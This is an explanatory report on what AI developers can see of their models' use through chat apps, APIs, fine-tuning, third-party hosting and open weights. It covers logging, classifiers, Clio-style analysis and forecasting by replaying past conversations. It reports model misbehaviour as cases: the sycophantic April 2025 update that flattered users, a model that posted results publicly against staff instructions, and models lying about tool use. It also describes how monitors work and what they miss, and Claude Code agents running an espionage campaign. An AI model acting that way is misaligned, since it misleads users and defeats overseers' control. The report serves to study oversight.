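# What AI developers can observe about their models under different forms of access

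## Ways of reaching a model and the signals each could carry

The developer of a large AI model, meaning the company that trained it, usually offers it in more than one way. The model may answer questions in a chat app, run inside other companies' software or run on a customer's own servers, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A customer is an organisation that gets access to the model through an interface or a licence, and it often has users of its own. The end user is the person or automated program whose request reaches the model. What a developer can learn about this use depends largely on which machines a request passes through and who runs them.

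### One request, from end user to model and back

Suppose an accounting firm sells a tax-help app. The firm pays to use a developer's model instead of training its own. Its app sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), and the model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company.

A woman types a question about home-office deductions into an accounting firm's app on her phone. The app can record her words, and so can anyone who administers the phone, such as an employer. The question then goes to the firm's server, which holds her account and her earlier questions. Before forwarding the question to the model's developer, the server usually adds system instructions (standing directions that the firm wrote for the model), a list of tools (functions in the firm's software that the model may call), and perhaps last year's tax return. *Structured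 Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an early form of this practice, in which a customer builds a mathematics helper by pasting each user's question below a few sample exchanges. In one of these, the model declines a question about a presidential election. The developer receives everything the accounting firm's server sends, and the woman's own words may be a small part of it.

The bundle arrives at a front server belonging to the developer or to a cloud company. The server checks the API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. Its operator can record the key, the time, the full text and the network address, which is normally that of the accounting firm's server, not the woman's phone. The operator may also run a classifier here, an automated model that scores a prompt, a response or a set of requests for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. The text then goes to the machines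 that run the model, which produce an answer, often after intermediate reasoning. Only the operator of those machines is sure to have that reasoning in full.

The answer may pass through another classifier on its way back to the accounting firm, which can log it with the woman's name. Sometimes the model's output is a tool call, such as a request to fetch a file or send an email. The firm's server carries out the call and sends the result back in a new request, so one question from her phone can reach the developer as a dozen requests. After reading the answer, the woman may or may not file her tax return. Unless the firm also handles the filing, no system in the chain records what she did, and the developer will learn of it only if she comes back and mentions it.

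Whether anyone makes these records, and how long they keep them, depends on product design and contracts. OpenAI's API documentation distinguishes two kinds of stored data. Abuse-monitoring logs, which the company uses to enforce its policies, may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them. Application state is the data a feature must store to work.

### Five access surfaces

An access surface is the route by which people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges the options by what a user may do with the model, from a closed app to a full download. What a developer can observe also depends on who runs the machines, so hosting outside the developer's servers counts as a separate surface.

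In a chat product, the developer runs the app or website as well as the model, so end users deal with the developer directly, with no customer in between. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls this hosted access and notes that users can generally do little beyond entering inputs and seeing outputs.

A raw API gives access to the model without the developer's app around it, as in the tax example. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) notes that, unlike a chat window, an API lets software send prompts automatically and may let it change the settings that control how the model picks each next word.

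Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a customer's own examples. When the developer offers it as a service, the customer uploads the examples and the developer trains the model on its own machines. The altered model stays on those machines, and the customer uses it through the API. Shevlane, writing when OpenAI was still planning to offer this for its GPT-3 models, imagined customers modifying a model without direct access to it, with the developer vetting each change they proposed.

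A model can be hosted on machines operated by a third party or the customer rather than the developer. A cloud company may run the model and sell access to it, or the customer may run it in its own data centre, which is usually called on-premises hosting. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on one's own hardware, from managed hosting, where another organisation manages the infrastructure. It uses "self-hosting" for both local hardware and rented cloud machines.

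The last surface is open weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and a model has open weights when anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release.

Hardware can be an obstacle to running an open-weight model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. That is one reason to let someone else run it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Shi (2026) drew on request logs from the last quarter of 2025 and observed that production users often access open-weight models through hosted APIs. These cases combine open weights with third-party hosting,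 and the host is the one able to log the requests.

### Seven signals

A signal is any trace of use or behaviour that a monitor, human or automated, could read. Seven kinds matter for comparing the surfaces.

- *Content* is the text, images or other material in prompts and responses. A provider that does not keep the content may still keep something derived from it, such as a classifier's score.
- *Context* is what surrounds the prompt: system instructions, tools, attached files. A request for a script that tries common passwords against a server looks like routine work if the instructions describe a security firm testing a client's systems. (The instructions may of course be false.)
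- *Reasoning text* is the intermediate writing that many models produce before the final answer, often called the chain of thought. A monitor may find a plan there that the answer leaves out.
- *Identity* is who the end user is. An API key or billing account identifies the customer at best. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, note that the users of a customer's application are harder to identify than paying users, and that doing so may take identity checks and data-sharing between companies.
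- *Linkage* is the ability to connect separate requests to one session, person or campaign. It does not require a name, since a stable random string on every request would do.
- *Outcomes* are what happened afterwards in the world: whether the code ran, whether the email went out, whether anybody lost money.
- *Changes to the model* include fine-tuning, edits to the weights and the removal of safeguards. Solaiman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can override safeguards even when nobody intends it, so this signal matters for well-meaning customers too.

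A developer can have some of the seven signals without the others. For example, an accounting firm might attach a random string to each of its users, which lets the developer link a user's requests without learning who the user is. A developer might also have a complete transcript without knowing what anybody did with the answer.

### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by models

A monitor may be looking for misuse, where a person deliberately uses the model to do harm, or misbehaviour, where the model itself acts against what its user or developer wanted.

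Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes break-ins at a series of businesses by criminals whom the company suspects of being affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. The criminals stole AI API keys, among other things, and one of them used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to target other organisations, including a French retail chain, which the attacker breached. Requests made with a stolen key appear under its owner's account, so even an accurate record of the key would have pointed to the wrong party.

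*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more mundane example of misbehaviour, in which a ChatGPT user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request could have meant clearing certain cells or removing whole rows. The model assumed whole rows and supplied code with no confirmation step or backup. The user ran it, lost all of the data, and came back to complain. Sheahan, who works at OpenAI, remarks that the fault would have been hard to detect without that complaint. The code was not malicious, and its effect depended on a spreadsheet on the user's computer.

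The two cases call for different signals. People who misuse a model have reason to hide, so the monitor needs signals of identity and linkage, which they will try to corrupt. When a model misbehaves, the end user is often the person harmed and is willing to describe what happened. The monitor then needs the context to establish what the user asked for, along with the reasoning text and some information about the outcome. The two cases can overlap. Sheahan also reports a conversation in which the model first cautioned a user against asking another person for money and then polished a message asking that person for a gift card. The model had gone along with a possible romance scam, but OpenAI would treat any attempt to mislead someone with the message as human misuse and handle it under its rules for users.

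### Seeing and acting

A developer may see a problem without being able to act on it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was, then ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned. They rely partly on outside partners and public sources to detect misuse. A developer can therefore learn of misuse without logs of its own, but it may then have no account to ban.

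O'Brien and colleagues list the responses available to the developer of a model behind an API, from narrow to drastic. The developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove features such as fine-tuning or tool use, forbid certain applications, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer can also patch the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

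Some of these responses require the developer to observe very little. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, journalists discover that people are using a company's model to run a campaign against a small country's government, and unknown operators are also using it to hunt for trade secrets. The company reduces the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, and identifies the culprits only afterwards. Such a broad limit works without knowing who is responsible, but it also restricts innocent users, and the disruption grows as more businesses depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either.

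Developers can also withdraw access when a model misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model whose misbehaviour included publishing results on a public site after staff told it to post them only to an internal channel.

### How the API became a safety measure

The idea that a developer should keep a model on its own servers partly to monitor it dates from the first commercial language models. When OpenAI (2020) launched its API, it publicly gave three reasons for not releasing the models themselves: revenue, the difficulty smaller organisations would have in running such large models, and the risk of misuse. The company could not predict what people would do with the models, and it could narrow API access later if necessary. It admitted customers to a private beta, reviewed each application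 before launch, asked who the application's end users would be, and reserved the right to cut off uses such as spam and harassment. The safety argument also favoured OpenAI's business model, which is a reason for some caution about the argument but does not refute it. Two years later, OpenAI reported that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most. If that is right, it strengthens the case for monitoring, since a list of dangers drawn up beforehand would have missed much of the misuse.

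Shevlane developed the practice into a general theory called structured access. The developer controls how users interact with the AI system, both to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Both aims matter because a rule built into a model does little to prevent harm if the user can train it away.

Shevlane's main argument is that withholding bits of information does not work for tools, because users either know too little to run the system at all or know enough to use it for anything. Researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that turns its output into text, because they worried about offensive replies. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, while others could not run it at all. Keeping a model on the developer's servers avoids this problem because people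 can use it without having a copy, and the developer can monitor use, block rule-breakers and withdraw a capability that turns out badly. Shevlane saw no way for the developer to directly monitor the use of copies on users' own hardware.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in developers, who have commercial interests. Shevlane replied that governments or civil-society bodies could set the rules for who gets which capabilities. That answers the concern about who decides, but it does less to protect the privacy of users' prompts, a problem Shevlane largely left to future privacy-preserving methods of monitoring.

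Solaiman's 2023 paper placed releases on a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, rather than sorting them into open and closed. Two years later, Solaiman and colleagues argued that a gradient of release is incomplete because a model can be available without being usable. They divided access into resourcing (whether people can afford to run the model), technical usability (whether they have the interface and skills to use it) and utility (whether it does what they need, for instance in their language). By these criteria, a closed model with a free chat window may be more accessible than an open one that needs $200,000 of chips.

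They count monitoring, rate limits and the power to block users among the benefits of remote APIs, and surveillance of sensitive inputs among the concerns. They also say that oversight takes more work as the number of users grows. Someone has to define misuse, find it, intervene and pay for all of this. Controlling the servers does not guarantee a good view of how a model is used. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is mostly about what developers lose when they publish weights, concede that providers of closed models see only a narrow part of what people do with them downstream.

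## What chat products show their developers

A chat product gives the developer more signals than any other form of access, because no customer stands between the developer and the end user. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the consumer versions of Anthropic's Claude have the most published evidence.

### What the app records

If the woman with the question about home-office deductions had typed it into ChatGPT instead of her accountant's app, OpenAI would have her account details, the whole conversation in order and her earlier conversations. If she had left memory on (a feature that carries facts from one chat into later ones), OpenAI would also have stored notes about her. The company wrote the system instructions and designed the screen, so its staff would know what instructions accompanied her question and what the screen looked like when she asked it.

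The app also records the user's reactions. She can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask the model to regenerate it, or complain in her next message. If she asked for tax advice, these reactions are good evidence of whether she liked the answer but much weaker evidence of whether the advice was right.

Developers can't always tell whether two users of a chat product are the same person. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, but they expected the number of people to be lower, since one person may have several accounts. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI counts these users by browser cookie, so anyone who clears their cookies looks like a new user.

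Developers can act during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run alongside the chat. If one detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a few kinds of cases, stop the reply. Staff can later warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends conversations showing acute distress to models the company considers better suited to them. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also get an alert when OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm.

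### Studying conversations without reading them

By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. No staff could read more than a sliver of that, and many users would object if they tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's way around both problems, a system in which AI models process the conversations and analysts see only summaries of groups. It works in five steps:

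1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Simple facts, such as the number of turns, need no model.
2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the answers that lie close together.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
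4. A model takes a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary. Another check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.
5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to something narrower.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

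Grouping conversations can reveal misuse that is not visible in any single one. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Investigators looked into the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

That investigation, however, did not have the privacy protections of Anthropic's Clio research, in which nobody reads the chats. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Clio is poor at finding one person doing one terrible thing, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

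Developers can also use Clio to check other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

By 2025 Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarisation to monitor models that operate a computer and to watch for possible cyber misuse. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to look for misuse across an account. This method is suited to detecting influence operations, in which each post may look harmless on its own.

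Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" in August 2026, after a pilot in which three outside groups used it for their own studies. The groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), each studied roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic had no say over the findings, but it altered or withheld some material that described how users had got around its safeguards, amounting to under 5% in each study.

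The pilot exposed a weakness in the method. If a researcher words a question badly, the model may sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can catch the mistake by reading the chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one every time. It can label a group of conversations "uncritical sycophancy" when Claude merely agreed with the user. Anthropic had checked Clio's accuracy on topics, but not on judgements about how Claude behaved or how users felt. It advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, which is a serious restriction for a safety team.

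Privacy is also disputed. Auditors from Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a local copy of Clio to leak private details from artificial chats, and they doubt that the audit settles the matter.

### What people use ChatGPT for

OpenAI's usage study fixed its categories in advance. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. (OpenAI gave the figure as 1.5 million when it announced the study.) One model removed personal details, and others then classified each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers saw only the resulting categories.

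Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, while writing and seeking information made up about 24% each by mid-2025. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

These shares are more reliable for some questions than for others. The researchers compared the classifiers with human judges on public chats, using Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored 0.83 on whether a message was for work, 0.56 on its topic, and 0.14 on whether the user seemed satisfied. The human judges agreed with one another only slightly more on satisfaction, at 0.20, so the low score is probably due less to the model than to the chats, in which people often do not say whether an answer helped them.

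The sample also leaves out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted chats, and accounts OpenAI had banned. These exclusions are sensible for a study of economics but would be a problem for a study of harm, because they remove known rule-breakers and many of the most vulnerable users.

### Estimates of mental-health distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of distress. It gives each estimate both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

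| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The denominator matters a great deal. Someone in crisis may send two messages about it and fifty about other things, which makes the share of messages look reassuringly small. With 700 million weekly users, 0.15% is about a million people every week. (The suicide row also mixes definitions: its message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, and its user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.)

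OpenAI cautioned that the estimates could change considerably as its methods improved, because small errors have a large effect when cases are rare. For example, if 70 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier might find all 70 but wrongly flag one in a thousand of the others. It would then flag about 170 people, and the estimate would be 0.17% instead of 0.07%. Missed cases are harder to estimate, since a person may be very unwell and never mention it to a chatbot.

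The classifiers also do not make diagnoses. Even clinicians who graded the model's replies in such conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures are good evidence that the problem involves a very large number of people, but they are too unreliable to give an exact count.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

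A week later, OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Part of a model's training is reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

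OpenAI's usual pre-launch tests gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

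The A/B test looked like a second opinion, but it measured much the same thing as the ratings, namely whether people liked the answers. Flattery does well on both. A larger pile of ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. The later usage study gives another reason for caution about ratings: 86% of them were thumbs-up, and after a thumbs-down the classifier was about as likely to judge the user's next message satisfied as dissatisfied. (That is the classifier with a kappa of 0.14, so either signal could be at fault.)

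After the update, users began posting examples of the flattery on social media. OpenAI reviewed early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI could make the repair quickly because it controlled the app. Before the launch, it had plenty of conversations to examine but no measure of sycophancy to apply to them.

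### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since started using old chats to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In this method, which it first called production evaluations and now calls deployment simulation, OpenAI cuts off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies is the forecast, which OpenAI can check against real conversations after release.

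Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In the main test they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, when they had improved the method but had not yet looked at the results. A few of the forecasts show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

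| Behaviour | Previous model | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The method works best when behaviour changes a lot. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But when Williams and colleagues looked at all 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate on average than assuming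 that nothing would change.

The worst forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, mostly because the replay setup did not match the real product closely enough, which OpenAI can probably fix. Emotional reliance was forecast to fall slightly, but its rate more than doubled, an error that is more worrying given what happened in April 2025.

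Replaying users' conversations has a large advantage over using invented tests because models have trouble telling replays from real conversations. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort transcripts, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replays and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would have a harder time recognising a replay as one.

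OpenAI did not expect these experiments to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at that volume a fault that occurred once in 200,000 messages would appear about 13,000 times a day. The replays also cover only one reply at a time, so they cannot show problems that develop as a user and a model influence each other over a long conversation.

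The ChatGPT tests left out many people's conversations. They used only data from users who allow OpenAI to use it for improving models, and they excluded Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history), employees' chats, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. Technical limits also ruled out any conversation with a file attached, so the tests could miss a fault that appears mainly when people upload documents. However, Williams and colleagues ran a separate test on 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees, with another model imitating the tools, and a judge model could barely tell the results from real sessions.

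Outsiders can do some of this forecasting without OpenAI's data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The developer's private data produces better forecasts, but for common faults the advantage is smaller than one might expect.

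### What stays outside the record

A chat log doesn't record what happens after the user stops typing. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot show what people do with Claude's answers. OpenAI learned about the ChatGPT user who lost spreadsheet data to a faulty macro because that user came back to complain, but many people presumably never report such problems.

People also spread their work over several products. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic study of 249,834 Claude chats from the Anthropic pilot, does not cover Claude Code or Claude Cowork, the products in which Claude acts as an agent. In ChatGPT, the share of messages asking for technical help fell from 12% to around 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents. Someone who saw only the chat data might have concluded that people were losing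 interest in code. A developer can try to link records across its own products, but it cannot see what the same person asks a competitor's model.

Users can also delete parts of the record. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats and Temporary Chats within 30 days, with some exceptions for security and legal duties. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, after the New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered most users, including those on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, but not Enterprise customers or those with zero-data-retention agreements.

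OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and a district judge rejected the objection in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI went back to its 30-day practice, but it had to keep what it had already stored under the order. For about four months, chats that users deleted disappeared from their screens but stayed on OpenAI's servers. This did little for safety monitoring, because OpenAI stored the copies separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team. The lawsuit also gave outsiders access to ordinary chat logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

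## What a raw API shows when each request arrives alone

When a customer builds its own product on a raw API, the AI developer does not run the app, so it lacks signals such as thumbs-down ratings and a user's earlier chats. It still receives a great deal of text, but the harder problem is often working out which pieces belong together.

### What a request contains

An API request is a block of structured text that names a model and contains a list of messages, each labeled as coming from the user or the model. The accounting firm with the tax-help app would add its system instructions and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it takes. The firm would send its API key with the request.

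The customer decides what to include in each request and has a financial reason to keep it short, because developers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, point out that API customers have an incentive to give the model only enough context for the task. An investigator might want much more. But complex tasks tend to come with long inputs, sometimes including whole files and datasets.

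Some things stay with the customer unless its software happens to send them:

- *The end user's screen.* The accounting firm's app might show the model's answer next to a photograph of a human accountant, or cut off the warning at the end.
- *The customer's other software.* The firm might check the answer with a second company's model and throw it away.
- *Actions on the customer's machines.* Suppose the firm defines a tool that files tax returns. The developer receives the description of the tool but not its code, and has only the firm's report of what happened when the tool ran.

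The last item depends on where the tool runs. According to OpenAI's data documentation, customers can run some tools on their own machines or in a hosted container, a temporary, isolated computing environment that OpenAI provides. OpenAI has the container's files while the container is active and discards them when it expires. A model can also use a remote MCP server, a third party's service that offers tools to models through a standard format called the Model Context Protocol. The third party's retention rules apply to whatever the model sends to that server.

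### How long OpenAI keeps API data

By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The retention period for application state, such as a stored conversation, depends on the endpoint, which is the address for one kind of request. These are some of the entries for customers on the default settings:

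| Endpoint | What it does | Abuse-monitoring log | Application state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | Answers a list of messages | 30 days | None, with small exceptions |
| Responses | Answers, with built-in tools | 30 days | At least 30 days by default |
| Conversations | Stores an exchange | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Threads | Stores an exchange for an assistant | 30 days | Until deleted |
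| Files | Stores uploads | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Batches | Processes many requests as one job | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Embeddings | Turns text into lists of numbers | 30 days | None |
| Audio transcription | Turns speech into text | None | None |
| Moderations | Checks content for harm | None | None |

By default, OpenAI stores each response from the Responses API for at least 30 days. Customers can turn this off with the "store" parameter. OpenAI's table is easy to misread on this point because it lists the application state for Responses as "None", with a pointer to a list of exceptions, and default storage is the main exception.

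Other exceptions are too brief to help an investigator much. OpenAI keeps audio output for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue. It keeps background responses for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect them. To avoid repeating work, it may hold encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machine that made them.

Under OpenAI's rules for transcription, someone who used the API only to transcribe stolen recordings would leave no abuse-monitoring log of what the recordings contained. The rule for images is stricter. OpenAI scans images that customers submit and keeps any that may show child sexual abuse so that a person can review them. It does this even for customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which it otherwise keeps no prompts or responses in its abuse logs.

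### Stored conversations and stateless calls

Suppose the woman with the tax question asks three questions in a row, and the accounting firm uses Chat Completions. This endpoint is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls for the model to use, so the firm's server has to send the whole conversation each time. The third request therefore contains her first two questions, the model's answers to them and her third question. OpenAI would normally delete all three requests from its logs within 30 days, and any remaining copy would be on the firm's server.

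If the firm used the Conversations endpoint instead, OpenAI would store the whole exchange in order, as a single object with its own identifier, until somebody deleted it. The engineer probably chose between the two endpoints based on how much code each required, but the choice also determined whether OpenAI would have anything to review when a complaint came in six weeks later.

Stored conversations are still a poor substitute for monitoring, because OpenAI's safety staff may never examine them. Customers can also delete them, so those with nothing to hide are likely to leave the longest records.

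With stateless calls, the last request in a conversation usually contains everything that came before, so an investigator who found it in time could read the whole exchange. The repeated text could also help the developer match requests that carry no common identifier. This stops working when the customer's software shortens the history to save money or divides one job among several agents that each receive only their own part.

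### What Anthropic could learn from API traffic

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, shows what a developer can and can't learn from API records. For the September 2025 edition, the first to include these records, Appel and colleagues used Clio's privacy-preserving methods to classify 1 million API transcripts from August 2025. The sample came from customers who accounted for about half of the use of Anthropic's own API, so it excluded traffic through cloud companies.

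The study classed use as automation when the user handed over a task with little back-and-forth or only gave feedback, and as augmentation when the user learned from the model, worked on a task with it or asked it to check something. Automation accounted for 77% of the API transcripts and augmentation for 12%. On Claude.ai, the chat product, the two were nearly even.

Anthropic (2026) repeated the comparison in January 2026, using 1 million records from each surface for one week of November 2025. About three-quarters of the API records showed automation, compared with 45% of the chats. Other measures also differed:

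| Measure | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 74% | 46% |
| User gives an instruction and Claude completes it | 64% | 32% |
| Claude judges the task successful | 49% | 67% |
| Estimated time for a person working without AI | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |

Each API record was a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a session, while each Claude.ai record was a whole conversation. Anthropic explained that API requests "arrive independently, with no metadata linking them to prior exchanges", so the researchers could not follow a conversation from one request to the next.

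Seeing each request alone probably exaggerates the contrast between API and chat use. A programmer who asks for a function, rejects it and asks for a better one is working on a task with the model, which counts as augmentation. If Anthropic sees only the last exchange, it may look like a simple order. Anthropic acknowledged that the nature of the records explains part of the difference between API and chat use. It suggested that the success rate was higher in chats because users can clarify and correct as they go. That is plausible, but a request from the middle of an unfinished job could also look like a failure. Businesses surely automate more through an API than people do in a chat window, but it is hard to tell from these records how much more.

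The researchers also had less opportunity to check their classifiers on API data. For Claude.ai, they compared some of the classifiers' answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats that users had given Anthropic permission to read by sending feedback. For the API, they used a mix of internal and artificial data.

API requests also give little information about where users are. Appel and colleagues mapped Claude.ai conversations by network address and found unusually heavy use in Utah. When they investigated, a notable fraction of it appeared possibly associated with coordinated abuse. They published no such map for the API, and one based on network addresses would mostly have shown where customers keep their servers.

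The three-quarters figure is out of date. In the March 2026 edition, based on a week in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation had fallen sharply in its API data. By then Claude Code, the company's coding agent, made up a large share of the API sample. Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic's system labelled each call as a separate task. Some of the change may reflect how Claude Code divides its work rather than how people use Claude.

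In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled continuously instead of for one week at a time, and it could describe whole Claude Code sessions. The median session that produced a blog post or article contained one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat that produced one. Because Anthropic makes Claude Code, it can build in a way to group a session's requests. Whether it can group requests from a customer's own software depends on what the customer sends.

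Anthropic also acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, so it began surveying users. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork (its agent for office work). The linked sessions did not include raw API use. Someone who uses Claude through an accounting firm's app is the firm's user, so Anthropic may have no way to survey them or link their answers to any requests.

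### Two intrusions run through AI agents

Claude Code normally runs on the user's computer, where it sends requests to Claude and carries out the commands Claude returns. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and then investigated. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world (Fortune, 2025).

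A human operator had set groups of Claude Code instances to work on the intrusions. According to Anthropic's executive summary, the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, at "physically impossible request rates". Request rate is a useful clue because a monitor can measure it without understanding the content, but a monitor that looked at requests one at a time would miss it. Coding agents doing legitimate work also send requests faster than anyone can type, so a rule based on speed alone would flag many programmers too.

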